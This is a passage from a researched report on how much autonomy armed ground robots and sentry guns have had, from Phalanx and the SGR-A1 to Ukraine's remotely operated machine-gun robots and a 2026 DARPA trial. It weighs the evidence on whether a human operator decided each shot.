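Even in these favourable conditions, Patriot missile batteries mistakenly shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, killing people on board. Requiring human approval before firing does not always prevent such mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes decided to shoot down an Iranian airliner because they believed it was a fighter descending to attack, although their Aegis system had correctly tracked it as climbing.

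Active protection systems use the same idea on land, destroying incoming rockets and missiles just before they hit a tank or other armoured vehicle. SIPRI found 17 designs, all of which can handle the whole sequence from detection to firing on their own, because nobody could authorise or even supervise a single shot in the time available. A system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launches it from at least 400 metres away. Scharre and Horowitz classify these systems as "on the loop", but in practice the crew chooses whether to have the system on or off.

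Israel's Trophy is one of these systems. When it is mounted on an unmanned vehicle, it reportedly shuts down if the vehicle loses contact with its remote operator. An operator's veto needs this safeguard, and at least one manufacturer seems to have built it into a weapon that fires at rockets.

### SWORDS in Iraq

Ground robots meant to shoot at people started with much less autonomy than Phalanx. In 2007 the US Army sent three SWORDS robots to Iraq. SWORDS was a version of the Talon bomb-disposal robot, about a metre tall, with a machine gun on top. An operator drove it, aimed the gun and fired by remote control, so it counts as teleoperated. Its makers didn't claim that it could choose targets.

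A person fully controlled the guns on the three SWORDS robots, but the Army never let them fire a shot, according to Strange Horizons, a science fiction magazine that reported on them in the year they arrived. The magazine also said the Army cut off the programme's funding almost immediately. The article doesn't cover later years, but there is no well-documented case of SWORDS firing at an enemy after that.

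The first ground robot to kill anyone in Iraq was probably improvised. The writer P. W. Singer reported in 2009 that an American unit had fixed Claymore mines to its MARCbots, small remote-controlled vehicles for looking under cars. In this unofficial use, soldiers drove the robots up to insurgents hiding in alleys, and a person chose each target and triggered each explosion.

### Could the SGR-A1 fire by itself?

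The hardest case to settle is the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that Samsung Techwin developed for the border between the two Koreas. A sentry gun is a fixed weapon station that watches an area for intruders. This one had cameras, heat and motion detectors, a loudspeaker for warnings, and a light machine gun with a range of 800 metres. It could search for and detect people by itself, but it is disputed whether it could also fire by itself.

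Samsung said that its sentry robots couldn't fire automatically. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) collected the main statements. In 2007, Popular Science reported that Samsung insisted a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button. In 2010, Samsung spokesman Huh Kwang-hak said the robots could watch automatically but "cannot automatically fire" at people or objects they detected.

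Several people outside the company said the opposite. A report by California Polytechnic State University for the US Office of Naval Research stated that either a soldier could fire the gun or the robot could fire it in an automatic mode. Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, and several news outlets also described the SGR-A1 as having an autonomous function. The number of these accounts isn't strong evidence by itself, since some may have repeated others.

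Velez-Green also counts a remark by Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team, as evidence for an automatic mode. Yoo said in 2007 that the final decision about shooting "should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green takes this to imply that the robot could make the decision. But an engineer might use the same words to explain why his team had left such a mode out.

Velez-Green also argues that South Korea had a reason to deny that an automatic mode existed. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, said the country had received a lot of bad press for having killer robots on its border. Velez-Green infers that neither Samsung nor the government could have admitted to the capability even if it existed. If he is right, the denials are very little evidence either way. He accepts that outsiders can't be sure, and Scharre and Horowitz also left the question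 open.

Accounts of how people were supposed to use the gun conflict much less:

- In July 2010 AFP's *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border*, citing the South Korean agency Yonhap, reported that the robot alerted a command centre, where an operator could order it to fire its gun or a grenade launcher.
- The same month Stars and Stripes, the US military newspaper, reported in *Machine-gun-toting robots deployed on DMZ* (2010) that people in a nearby command centre operated the robots remotely.
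- Human Rights Watch, which had every reason to highlight an automatic mode, wrote in a 2012 photo caption that the robot fires "if a human grants the command".
- In 2013 Samsung told TribLive that a person in a remote bunker had to decide to fire. The same article mentions experts who thought an operator could hack the robot to let it decide for itself.
- SIPRI wrote in 2017 that the robot could reportedly only raise the alarm before a person took over, and that each one needed at least an operator and a commander.

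So the permitted use was approval before firing or plain teleoperation, whatever the hardware could do.

AFP reported that the operator could order the robot to fire if he could not identify an intruder through the cameras and loudspeaker. Soldiers usually treat doubt about who someone is as a reason to hold fire. The rule was different here probably because the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the fortified strip between North and South Korea, was supposed to have no civilians in it. According to Velez-Green, Samsung's engineers programmed the robot to treat any human there as an enemy. An operator who presumed the same still gave the order to fire, but he had much less to decide.

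Velez-Green thinks it would be acceptable in this setting for the operator to have only a veto. He argues that waves of attackers could overwhelm operators who had to approve every shot, and that a sniper could escape while the operator was approving one. Since anyone who gets into the zone is presumably a combatant, he thinks a robot that fires by itself would deter an invasion at little risk to civilians.

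StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008) reported that South Korea had halted an earlier plan for armed robots after a year-long test, because the sensors couldn't reliably detect refugees or North Korean soldiers trying to cross. If the sensors need to detect refugees, the demilitarized zone can't be assumed free of civilians. A North Korean soldier crossing alone may also be defecting. The SGR-A1 could reportedly recognise raised arms as surrender, but that wouldn't help someone who hadn't understood the warning.

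It is unclear where the SGR-A1 served. AFP reported that one robot was on trial at a guard post in the central part of the DMZ in June 2010. SIPRI says the gun never entered service in the zone, because the 1953 armistice prohibits such weapons there, and that the South Korean army tried it in Afghanistan and Iraq instead. The SGR-A1 was out of use by 2017, and there is no confirmed case of one shooting anybody.

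### The Super aEgis II and its customers

Nobody disputes that the Super aEgis II, another South Korean sentry gun, could fire by itself, because its manufacturer, DoDAAM, said it could. DoDAAM introduced the gun in 2010. New Atlas described a turret that could lock onto people kilometres away, day or night and in any weather, and the company said it could detect a person at 3 km by day and 2.2 km at night. IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* describes the gun as able to detect human targets and fire at them autonomously.

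Simon Parkin's *Killer Robots: The Soldiers That Never Sleep* (2015), a BBC report from DoDAAM's home city of Daejeon, quotes the engineer Jungsuk Park, who says the original version of the company's gun had an automatic firing system. All of the buyers asked for safeguards because "they were concerned the gun might make a mistake". DoDAAM therefore changed the system so that the operator has to type a password to unlock the gun's ability to fire, and then give the command to shoot by hand.

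According to SIPRI, the redesigned gun can still fire without supervision, but it can also be set to require an operator's approval before firing or to let the operator veto it. Whether the Super aEgis II counts as an autonomous weapon in practice therefore depends on which setting its owner chooses. DoDAAM told researchers that all its users had chosen to require approval, but that evidence comes from the company that sells the gun.

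By 2015 DoDAAM claimed to have sold more than 30 of the guns. Parkin says they guarded sites including three air bases in the United Arab Emirates, the royal palace in Abu Dhabi and an armoury in Qatar. The customers' caution is understandable, because these places have employees, delivery drivers and visitors, and the gun couldn't distinguish friend from enemy. South Korea also reportedly tested the gun at the DMZ, where its makers could assume that anything moving was hostile.

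Park expected the turrets to need a person less over time. He thought that within a decade the software would recognise a type of enemy from the uniform. He also said that DoDAAM would advise against a turret without the safeguards but would build what the customer wanted. The safeguards therefore depended mainly on the buyers, and a buyer with a more urgent need could order a turret without them.

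### The Gaza border

Israel's Sentry Tech appears to be the only one of these sentry guns with much of a record of shooting people. Rafael, an Israeli arms company, completed it in 2007, and the army placed the guns in small fortified posts along the border with Gaza. Each post holds a heavy machine gun under a protective cover and is connected to a control room by fibre-optic cable.

The system could detect a person and keep the gun on him, but it reportedly couldn't fire without an operator. In the procedure SIPRI describes, the system alerts the operator that someone has entered the area, and the operator takes control. He looks at the person through the cameras, gives a warning over the loudspeaker, and decides whether to shoot based on what the person does.

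Israeli soldiers have reportedly shot dozens of people this way, with the first reported death in December 2008, during Israel's offensive in Gaza. Israeli sources have said that authorising a lethal shot is complex but can take less than two minutes, and that opening the gun's cover is often enough to make people turn back. Two minutes would be too slow against a missile, but it leaves time for a warning and a second opinion when someone is walking towards a fence. Approval before firing establishes only that a person made each decision, so it doesn't show that all the shootings were justified.

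Guardium, an armoured vehicle about the size of a jeep, patrolled the same border. Its autonomy was in its driving, as it could either follow a programmed route by itself or take commands from an operator. It was used mainly for surveillance. Descriptions mention lethal weapons as an option, but there is no well-documented case of it firing at anyone, and little public information about who would have given the order.

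### Uran-9 in Syria

Russia went further than most countries by testing armed ground robots in the war in Syria. Defense News mentions these trials in a 2019 report on the growing number of such robots at arms fairs. The best-known was the Uran-9, a tracked vehicle with a 30 mm cannon and anti-tank missiles, which Russia tested there in 2018. Publicity suggested that it had some ability to drive and find targets by itself, but operators in a control vehicle were in charge of its weapons.

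The trials reportedly went badly. According to press accounts of a Russian military institute's findings, operators repeatedly lost contact with the vehicle, and among buildings they could control it from only a few hundred metres away instead of the expected several kilometres. The gun and sensors also had problems. This evidence is second-hand, but it fits a problem that all radio-controlled guns have on land. A teleoperated robot can't do anything useful when its link fails, so its owners have a strong reason to want one that can carry on alone.

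### ATLAS and the request for speed

In early 2019, the US Army's Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System (ATLAS) set off an argument about autonomous firing. The system was meant to help the gunners of crewed ground combat vehicles aim. In a notice to industry, the Army asked for technology that could acquire, identify and engage targets "at least three times faster than the current manual process" (quoted in DSIAC's *U.S. Army Clarifies Rules on Autonomous Armed Robots*, 2019).

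Some commentators took the word "engage" to mean that the Army wanted a gun that would choose targets and fire by itself. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the Center for a New American Security survey, told the news site Defense One that any revision had to make clear how autonomous the system would be and what part people would play in using force.

The Army then revised the notice to stress the role of humans and to say that the project remained under Directive 3000.09. An official told Defense One that the Army was not putting machines in a position to kill anyone. The Army also promised "talking points" for a meeting with industry on 12 March, according to the BBC's *US seeks to allay fears over killer robots*.

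The BBC article says both that humans would still be able to veto the robots' actions and that the directive requires a human finger on every trigger. These are different arrangements, and the directive doesn't require the second, since it has a class for autonomous weapons. DSIAC makes a similar mistake when it describes the rule that a human decides every use of lethal force as one that lets humans veto what the machine proposes. The roboticist Noel Sharkey objected at the time that a veto alone would not be meaningful human control.

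A request for speed can be met without removing the gunner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crew takes 30 seconds to find a target, identify it, aim and fire, and that 6 of those seconds are for deciding whether to shoot. Working three times faster would mean finishing in 10 seconds. If software cuts the searching and aiming from 24 seconds to 4, the gunner still has 6 seconds to decide. But the decision now takes up 60% of the total instead of 20%, so anyone who wants more speed will look first at shortening it.

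### The M113 experiments

Defense News reported in 2019 that the US Army had resisted arming ground robots for years and still had no programme to put armed robots into service. Raytheon and Lockheed Martin had just demonstrated one at an Army site in Alabama, firing a Javelin anti-tank missile from a small tracked robot that a person controlled remotely.

For its own experiments, the Army refurbished four old M113 tracked troop carriers as robots and stripped two Bradley fighting vehicles to serve as control vehicles. Osborn's *Army Robot Vehicles Call for Fires in Test, Attack Targets* describes a mission in which the people stayed behind cover while the robots scouted ahead. The robots called for indirect fire (artillery or mortars shooting from elsewhere), then attacked targets with their own weapons.

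Jeff Langhout, who directed the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center, said the robots fired their own weapons only when people directed them to. Osborn is less clear about who controls the indirect fire, which matters as much to the people being targeted as who fires the robot's own gun. A robot that "calls for" artillery might only be passing on a request an operator has approved, or its software might be choosing where the shells should land.

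The Army officials expected to give the robots more to do, and eventually planned to have one operator control a small group of vehicles. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who led the Army's work on new combat vehicles, called the radio network one of the greatest challenges, because a robot can lose its signal behind a rock, in a gully or round the corner of a building. Osborn thought the technology to find and destroy a target without a person was "basically here", and that policy was the main obstacle. James Tinsley, a defence consultant, told Defense News the same year that autonomous weapons were "a bridge too far at the moment". Osborn and Tinsley may have had different tasks in mind, since it's much easier to hit a tank on a test range than to recognise a civilian in a town.

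### The record so far

| Weapon | Claimed capability | Who was supposed to decide to fire | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Selects and fires by itself | Machine, with a crew veto | In service since 1980 |
| SWORDS | Remote control | Operator | Three in Iraq; no confirmed shots |
| SGR-A1 | Disputed | Operator, with a commander present | Trials; no confirmed shots |
| Super aEgis II | Can fire by itself | Operator, after entering a password | Guards sites in the Gulf; no confirmed shots |
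| Sentry Tech | Detects and aims by itself | Operator | Reportedly dozens of people shot |
| Guardium | Drives itself | Unclear | Border patrols; no confirmed shots |
| Uran-9 | Remote control, some automation | Operator | Trials in Syria with serious link problems |
| ATLAS | Finds targets and helps to aim | Gunner in the vehicle | Development project |
| Converted M113s | Remote control, some automation | People in control vehicles | Army experiment |

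In every ground case with decent evidence of who fired, a person chose the target and gave the order. The weapons that people merely supervised fired at missiles and rockets. Technical limits explain only part of this, because the Super aEgis II could fire by itself, but its buyers asked for a version that wouldn't.

The evidence is weaker than the number of cases suggests, because most of it comes from manufacturers and armies describing their own weapons. Only Sentry Tech seems to have been used against people often enough to show how operators behaved. Because it was stationary, it could also use a cable, an advantage that mobile robots lack. The Super aEgis II that Parkin saw was on a cable too. The Uran-9's operators had to rely on radio, and they kept losing the connection.

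## What do armed ground robots in Ukraine decide for themselves?

Ukraine uses ground robots on a far larger scale than any of the earlier trials, mostly for transport. Its Defence Ministry counted more than 25,000 supply and evacuation missions in August 2026, 3.3 times as many as in January, according to Military Times' *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots* (2026). A human operator almost always controls the robots, usually over the Starlink satellite network.

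In every well-described case of an armed ground robot shooting at people in Ukraine, the operator decided to fire. In UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Builds Its Ground Robots for the Kill Zone*, Ihor Shmyryov describes an operator who controls the robot remotely, watches it and makes the key decisions during the mission. Shmyryov heads the ground robot department at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology incubator.

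Ukraine wants more automation than its armed ground robots have now. The Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine's 'Future Force' Interview Series* describes the goal as "Level 4" automation, in which software handles most of the work but a human operator always makes the final decision to move, fire or detonate. This would be level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Current practice is closer to teleoperation with some help from software.

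### Which steps the software handles

Some robots can drive themselves. In 2026 soldiers of the "Lava" regiment, part of Ukraine's National Guard, sent one nearly 20 kilometres along a planned route without an operator steering it. According to UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission*, they first scanned the route with a laser sensor and built a 3D model of the terrain. The robot then used its cameras and sensors to recognise the ground and any obstacles.

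The regiment calls this the first mission of its kind in the world, a claim based on its own statement and video. "Combat mission" seems to refer to the conditions, since neither UNIAN nor UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) mentions a gun on the robot. Both suggest that the technology will be most useful for evacuating the wounded. Under the "Level 4" rule, a person always decides when the robot moves. The mission fits that rule only if choosing the route beforehand counts as deciding.

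Software on armed robots also helps to find and follow targets. In an interview for *Inside The Effort To Build Ukraine’s Ground Robot Arsenal* (Altman, 2026), Brave1's chief executive, Andrii Hrytseniuk, said that all of Ukraine's combat turrets have elements of AI and wouldn't be effective enough without it. The software recognises, classifies and tracks objects, and recommends to the operator what to do.

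The operator's controls can be very simple. A photo caption in *War's next tech leap* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a machine-gun turret with day and thermal cameras that Ukrainian units began using in 2024. The operator controls it with a tablet, sometimes from a dugout hundreds of metres away. The mount stabilises the gun, which makes targets easier to hit, but the operator still chooses them.

### The machine gun at the crossroads

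The best-known armed robot of the war is the Droid TW 12.7, made by the Ukrainian company DevDroid. It carries a 12.7 mm Browning machine gun, and Ukraine's Defence Ministry approved it at the end of 2024. In 2025 soldiers of the Third Separate Assault Brigade used one in place of an infantry team at a crossroads that Russian troops kept trying to take. The soldiers say it held the position for 45 days.

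According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Gun-Wielding Robot Holds Frontline Solo for Over a Month*, the operator sent the robot out each morning from a safer location to watch the crossroads and fire on Russian troops. Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks* adds that it withdrew to a covered place each evening. Every two days it also went back for maintenance and ammunition from a team more than two miles behind the front, according to LBC's *Ukraine deploys robotic machine gunner that held back Russian troops for weeks*. These accounts are consistent if the robot worked day shifts, with a longer service every second day. None of them explains who or what covered the crossroads at night.

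The AI capabilities that LBC reports are for driving over rough ground, not shooting, so they need not conflict with Defence Leaders' description of the robot as "remotely operated". *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that drones overhead detected Russian movement and passed targeting data to the remote operator. Hrytseniuk's remark about turrets suggests that software may also have helped to track targets. Nobody claims that the robot chose a target or opened fire by itself.

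LBC's figure of 15 miles is the robot's maximum control range, not this operator's distance from it. UNITED24 Media says only that the operator was in a safer place. On a different mission with the same model, the operator was a little over a kilometre away.

When the operator selected a target, it was probably often an area rather than a particular person. Much of the shooting was suppressive fire, which means firing at an area to stop people from moving through it. The robot also responded to calls for fire, in which other soldiers asked for shots at a place. The operator still decided whether to shoot, but he must often have relied on what a drone crew or another unit had seen, much like a pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range.

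Almost all of this comes from Mykola Zinkevych, the unit's commander (callsign "Makar"), who gave his account to DevDroid, which sells the robot, and to several news outlets. He told the Telegraph that the Russians never realized they were facing a robot and never hit it, but UNITED24 Media reports several failed Russian attempts to destroy it. These accounts could both be true if the Russians thought they were shooting at soldiers with a machine gun. The 45-day figure also comes from the unit itself.

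NV's *Ukraine’s unmanned ground vehicles are reshaping the war* describes an ambush on 10 December 2025 in which the operator, not the robot, identified the target and fired. Thick fog had grounded small drones, and the 5th Separate Assault Brigade expected Russian armour to try a quick dash forward, so it placed a Droid TW 12.7 beside the road. The robot's cameras scanned ahead, and when a Russian armoured transporter appeared on the operator's monitor, he opened fire.

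DevDroid's smaller TW 7.62 has also been in combat. Militarnyi's *Italian Army Tests Ukrainian DevDroid Combat UGVs* (2026) mentions that one helped repel a Russian assault and destroyed two drones lying in ambush. The article gives no details of who aimed or fired.

### Lyptsi, and the position that "robots alone" captured

In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia brigade attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and small aerial drones. The robots watched the enemy, cleared mines and fired machine guns. Ryan (2026), a retired Australian general, considers the attack one of the war's more significant examples of drone combat but doesn't call it fully autonomous, because the vehicles needed human operators.

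The Wall Street Journal watched Ukrainian footage of an assault by the same brigade, which appears to be this one. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots* quotes the newspaper's description of a Russian drone that nearly destroyed a ground robot, "which fired back at the Russian line". Given Ryan's account, an operator somewhere behind the front was doing the firing back. (404 Media dates the assault to December 2025, probably by mistake.)

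In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine had taken an enemy position using only robots and drones. He said the Russians had surrendered and Ukraine had suffered no losses, but he didn't name the operation. 404 Media thought the Khartiia assault fitted the description, but the Journal hadn't reported any surrender there. *Inside Ukraine’s robot war revolution* instead identifies the operation as one in the Kharkiv region in the summer of 2025, when Zinkevych's unit had orders to take a fortified Russian position.

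*'Robots don't bleed'*, a CNN report by Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko (2026), describes two Russian soldiers surrendering to ground robots and drones controlled by a pilot miles from the front. Zinkevych told CNN that nobody fired a shot. He also said it was the first time in history that robots and drones had stormed a position and taken prisoners without infantry, a claim that Kottasová and colleagues call hard to corroborate.

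So "robots alone" meant that no Ukrainian soldiers went with them. The two Russians survived because someone watching them on a screen understood that they were surrendering. Neither rule-writing method described earlier could supply that kind of judgment.

Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line*, describes an attack on five Russian soldiers who had slipped behind Ukrainian lines and hidden in some small buildings north of Dobropillya. Operators controlling three aerial drones and two ground robots with heavy machine guns killed all five, who never heard the robots coming. Having a human operator doesn't guarantee soldiers a chance to surrender, and Noone doesn't report whether these five had one.

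Robots also can't yet hold captured ground without help. Even after the most publicised robot assaults, soldiers have had to come up and secure the ground, according to The Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches ‘Army of Robots’ initiative*. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told CNN that ground drones would probably struggle to hold territory, and compared them to tanks without infantry.

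### NC13 and Operation Vivaldi

After the crossroads and the surrender, the Third Assault Brigade enlarged Zinkevych's platoon into a separate strike unit called NC13. According to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, the brigade created the unit in August 2025 to carry out special operations, sabotage and ambushes, and to bomb dugouts.

*How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* (Tucha, 2026) gives NC13's own figures. Over nine months, the unit counted more than 60 assault and special operations with robots, and 103 sabotage missions in which robots went behind Russian lines. It also claims to have saved 6,000 lives, but Zinkevych's explanation shows that this is a count of soldiers who didn't have to go on missions. For example, destroying a dugout might take up to eight people, but NC13 sends two explosive ground robots instead.

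The operator of an explosive robot makes different decisions from the operator of a machine gun. The robot is the ammunition, so the operator selects a target by driving the robot to it, fires by detonating the charge, and gets only one try. Under the "Level 4" standard, a person makes both decisions. The operator may have a good view of a dugout's entrance but little idea of who is inside.

In autumn 2026 the Third Army Corps, to which NC13 belongs, used many such robots in Operation Vivaldi, a counteroffensive around the eastern town of Lyman. Tucha reports that it had retaken 176 square kilometres and captured at least 250 Russian soldiers. Heavy bomber drones carried explosive ground robots and dropped them, a tactic NC13 also used. According to Ryan, the corps landed robots beside and behind Russian positions to suppress enemy drone crews. Other robots laid and cleared mines, breached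 obstacles, fired grenade launchers, brought up supplies and evacuated the wounded.

Ryan stresses that the robots supported infantry and didn't replace it. He gives a good account of where they went and what they carried, but doesn't describe how their operators controlled each attack. Vivaldi is therefore evidence that Ukraine can use ground robots in a large offensive, but we can learn very little from it about how much the robots did by themselves.

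### How many people it takes

Published accounts from Ukraine don't yet show one person running anything close to a dozen armed robots, though the numbers they give are incomplete. With that many robots per operator, software would have to make many of the decisions, whatever the official policy was.

| Action | Machines | People at the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptsi assault, December 2024 | About 50 aerial drones and an unknown number of ground robots | Unknown |
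| Crossroads, 2025 | One Droid TW 12.7, with drones overhead | One operator mentioned for the robot; drone crews not counted |
| Surrender in the Kharkiv region, summer 2025 | Ground robots and aerial drones, numbers unknown | CNN mentions one pilot |
| Ambush in fog, December 2025 | One Droid TW 12.7 | One operator |
| Attack near Dobropillya | Three aerial drones and two ground robots | Several operators, number unknown |
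| Buria grenade launcher on a ground robot | One robot | Two operators |

CNN's report of a single pilot could be a simplification, since several machines took part. Where the numbers are clear, each armed robot has at least one person assigned only to it. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine*, Jacob Parakilas of the research institute RAND Europe writes that because people still operate the robots remotely, the robots don't drastically reduce the number of people an army needs, but mostly change who gets killed when the enemy hits something.

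### Forty-eight hours "autonomously"

The last weapon in the table, Buria, is much less independent than its specifications may suggest. It is a turret with a 40 mm automatic grenade launcher, made by the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics. News Anyway, citing figures from the newspaper Ukrainska Pravda, reports that it can operate autonomously for up to 48 hours, store data on up to 256 targets and calculate trajectories. A reader could mistake this for the ability to attack all those targets with nobody in charge.

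The 48 hours of "autonomy" most likely refer to the power supply. In Ukrainian, as in Russian, a device's "autonomy" ordinarily means how long it runs between charges. Long battery life would be worth advertising for Buria, which began as a fixed weapon in a concealed position, where a soldier could be killed changing the battery. Another Ukrainian unit showed DW, the German broadcaster, a machine-gun robot that can stay on standby for a long time on its batteries. This reading is an inference, because Frontline Robotics doesn't explain what it means by "autonomy" in the News Anyway report, but the description there doesn't mention firing without an operator.

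The other two features help with aiming. Grenades fly in a high arc, so the turret has to calculate the launcher's angle for a given distance. If it also stores the positions of targets, an operator can presumably return to one without aiming from scratch. He would still have to decide whether the target was worth shooting at and whether the people there earlier had left.

Mykyta Rozhkov, the company's chief business development officer, says that when Buria rides on a ground robot, two operators 20 to 50 kilometres away are "driving it through the forest lines" to stop small groups of Russian infantry. The same report says that the robot drives autonomously, but Rozhkov's description, which leaves little room for autonomy, is the better evidence. His long-term aim is to defend areas "without humans", which he says would keep Ukrainian soldiers safe.

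### Do any of them fire at drones without approval?

One piece of evidence, however, suggests that some systems may fire without an operator's decision. After Hrytseniuk described turret software that gives the operator recommendations, Altman asked whether the systems acquire a target, work out its distance, altitude and speed, and "open fire on their own". Hrytseniuk answered "Yes", then said he would avoid technical details because Ukraine was ahead of Russia in this area.

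Hrytseniuk's one-word answer is hard to interpret because the question had several parts, and he may have been agreeing with its general point. The answer doesn't fit easily with his previous one, that the operator receives recommendations, or with his colleague Shmyryov's statement that the operator makes the key decisions. Hrytseniuk won't discuss the details, so the contradiction remains unresolved.

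But the exchange was about shooting down aerial drones, and automatic fire would make sense against those. An explosive drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres in ten seconds, so an operator who has to notice it, aim and approve the shot may well be too late. Navies made the same argument for Phalanx. A small drone also has nobody on board who could be killed. Captain Oleksandr Yabchanka, who commands the robots of Ukraine's Da Vinci Wolves Battalion, told Janes (2026) that he wanted an anti-drone weapon "which is moving and has autonomy".

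Unlike a ground robot, Phalanx stays on its ship and can't easily shoot at a pedestrian. Hrytseniuk puts the robots that attack Russian soldiers and those that shoot down drones in a single category, with the same range of machine guns. If such a turret can fire at drones by itself, only software and orders stop it from firing at people by itself, as with the Super aEgis II. No published case from Ukraine shows a ground robot shooting a person without an operator's decision.

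### When the link fails

Most of the pressure to change this comes from lost connections. Jamming and terrain can interrupt a robot's radio link, and Parakilas notes that bad weather can too. An operator can instead use a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. But the cable limits how far the robot can go, and blasts, shrapnel or rough ground can cut it.

Cables also suit ground robots badly because most of these robots go forward and come back, while fibre-optic control makes sense mainly for one-way trips, Hrytseniuk told Altman. He first said that Ukraine didn't use it on ground robots at all, then corrected this to a very small percentage. Most ground robots therefore depend on radio or satellite links, and some autonomy is the obvious backup if those links fail.

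Operators are also targets. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article, reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week to Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit. Moving operators further back makes them safer but more dependent on a long-range link.

How much autonomy helps when a robot loses its signal depends on the robot's job. A supply robot that can follow a route by itself can still finish the delivery or go home. The Lava regiment gives this as a main reason for its self-driving system, which is meant to keep working through communication failures, including Starlink outages. Self-driving also frees the operator from steering to look out for mines and enemy drones.

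If the robot loses contact with its operator, self-driving would help it get away or reach a place with a signal. The gun is a harder problem, because its designer has to decide whether it may keep firing without the operator. The accounts of the Droid and the Buria don't include their makers' decisions on this, which a soldier whose flank depends on the robot would want to know.

Autonomy also needs computing power. Parakilas points out that putting the computer on the robot makes the robot more complicated and expensive, while putting it elsewhere means the robot again needs a link to it. He thinks these robots' autonomy has so far mostly been for specific tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions for the operator.

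Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Defence Ministry's AI centre, thinks the ability to work under heavy jamming is the key to the contest with Russia. According to UNIAN, citing his interview with the Associated Press, AI can automate "part of the chain of engagement", though he didn't specify which part, and 100% autonomy isn't the goal.

### The Army of Robots

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until Zelensky dismissed him in July 2026, has been less careful about where autonomy should end. He wants robots eventually to replace Ukraine's infantry. On 26 September he launched a private initiative called the Army of Robots, which Military Times reports will include a venture fund, its own defence companies and a research arm. It follows his 2022 Army of Drones, which helped to create Ukraine's drone industry.

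He has set two deadlines. He told Defense News that within six months he wants a "confirmed battlefield result" from a humanoid-like robot. According to the Indian Express, his presentation defined that result as a humanoid killing an enemy soldier. Within a year he wants an assault with no infantry involved. Zinkevych's unit says it already did that in 2025. Mediafax's *Ucraina anunță un nou proiect militar* (2026), a Romanian report, suggests that the new element in the planned operation would be robots and drones communicating with one another through algorithms. At present people do most of that coordinating.

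The humanoids would start with simple jobs such as reloading a machine gun, changing a battery or installing a sensor. The robot at the crossroads had to leave every two days to be reloaded and recharged. If another robot could do that work, the gun might stay out for weeks without a person going near it.

The initiative's backers haven't defined human control consistently. Its website says that the answer to Russia is "full autonomy: robots that fight, scout, evacuate, and supply", as quoted in NDTV's *In 'Avengers: Age Of Ultron' Moment* (2026). The narrator of its AI-generated launch video says that people "control the systems from a safe distance". These statements are compatible if "full autonomy" is only a dramatic way of saying that no soldiers go forward. If the phrase is meant literally, the video's claim about human control is wrong.

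According to Fedorov's launch statement, as reported in *Former Defence Minister Fedorov announced launch of "Army of Robots"*, a sensor first detects a threat and then a robot enters the danger zone, where its jobs include defending positions and engaging targets. The statement doesn't specify who or what decides to fire. It also doesn't use the term "supervised autonomy" or mention rules of engagement, so there's no basis for saying that the Army of Robots uses the term for a robot that acts alone within such rules.

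The project is still mostly a plan. Fedorov's video shows humanoid and crab-like machines that Ukraine mostly doesn't use in combat, and Tech.eu's *Make robots fight instead of people* (2026) reports that he was still looking for someone to lead the technical work. Some Ukrainian developers doubt that walking robots are worth building when wheels and tracks are cheaper and more stable.

Fedorov justifies the hurry by pointing to Russia, which he says copies Ukrainian inventions quickly and builds them in larger numbers. The evidence about Russia's own armed ground robots is less solid. Ryan reports that Russian forces have packed old tanks with explosives and used them as remote-controlled bombs, which do not choose their own targets. Hrytseniuk and a Ukrainian robot commander who spoke to DW, neither of them neutral, both say that Ukraine's ground robots are ahead of Russia's.

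Fedorov worries most about a future Russian drone that works entirely by itself, without a communication link. Al Bayan's *A Soldier Who Does Not Sleep* relays, in Arabic, his remarks to the Washington Post that such technology will reach the battlefield anyway and that the open question is who uses it first. He thinks Ukraine should get it and gain an advantage before helping to write the rules for it.

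## Who fires in the robots that other armies are testing now?

Armies outside Ukraine can take more time to decide how much to leave to the machine, because they are not testing it in combat. In recent American and British trials, software has done most of the driving and much of the searching. Where the organisers have described an attack, a person gave an order first. But an order can cover a single shot, or it can start a series of actions that the robot completes without further approval.

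### Four vehicles at Fort Knox

The most fully described trial took place on 15 October 2026 at Fort Knox, Kentucky. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops experimental technology for the US military, sent out four driverless vehicles from its RACER programme, short for Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency. Campbell and Slayton (2026), in *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets*, report that US European Command asked for the trial. It wanted to explore whether robots could go ahead of American troops and find enemy forces. (Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* attributes the request to European allies, probably by confusing them with the American command.)

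The published accounts agree on the order of events:

1. The operator received a simulated warning of a threat, based on satellite images.
2. The operator gave the mission to the four vehicles, which drove themselves.
3. One vehicle went ahead while the other three waited. Halfway up a hill it detected a possible target, stopped and waited for orders.
4. Two more vehicles moved up to cover it.
5. With a human's approval, a simulated rocket hit a target about 300 yards away.
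6. The last vehicle came forward over the ridge.

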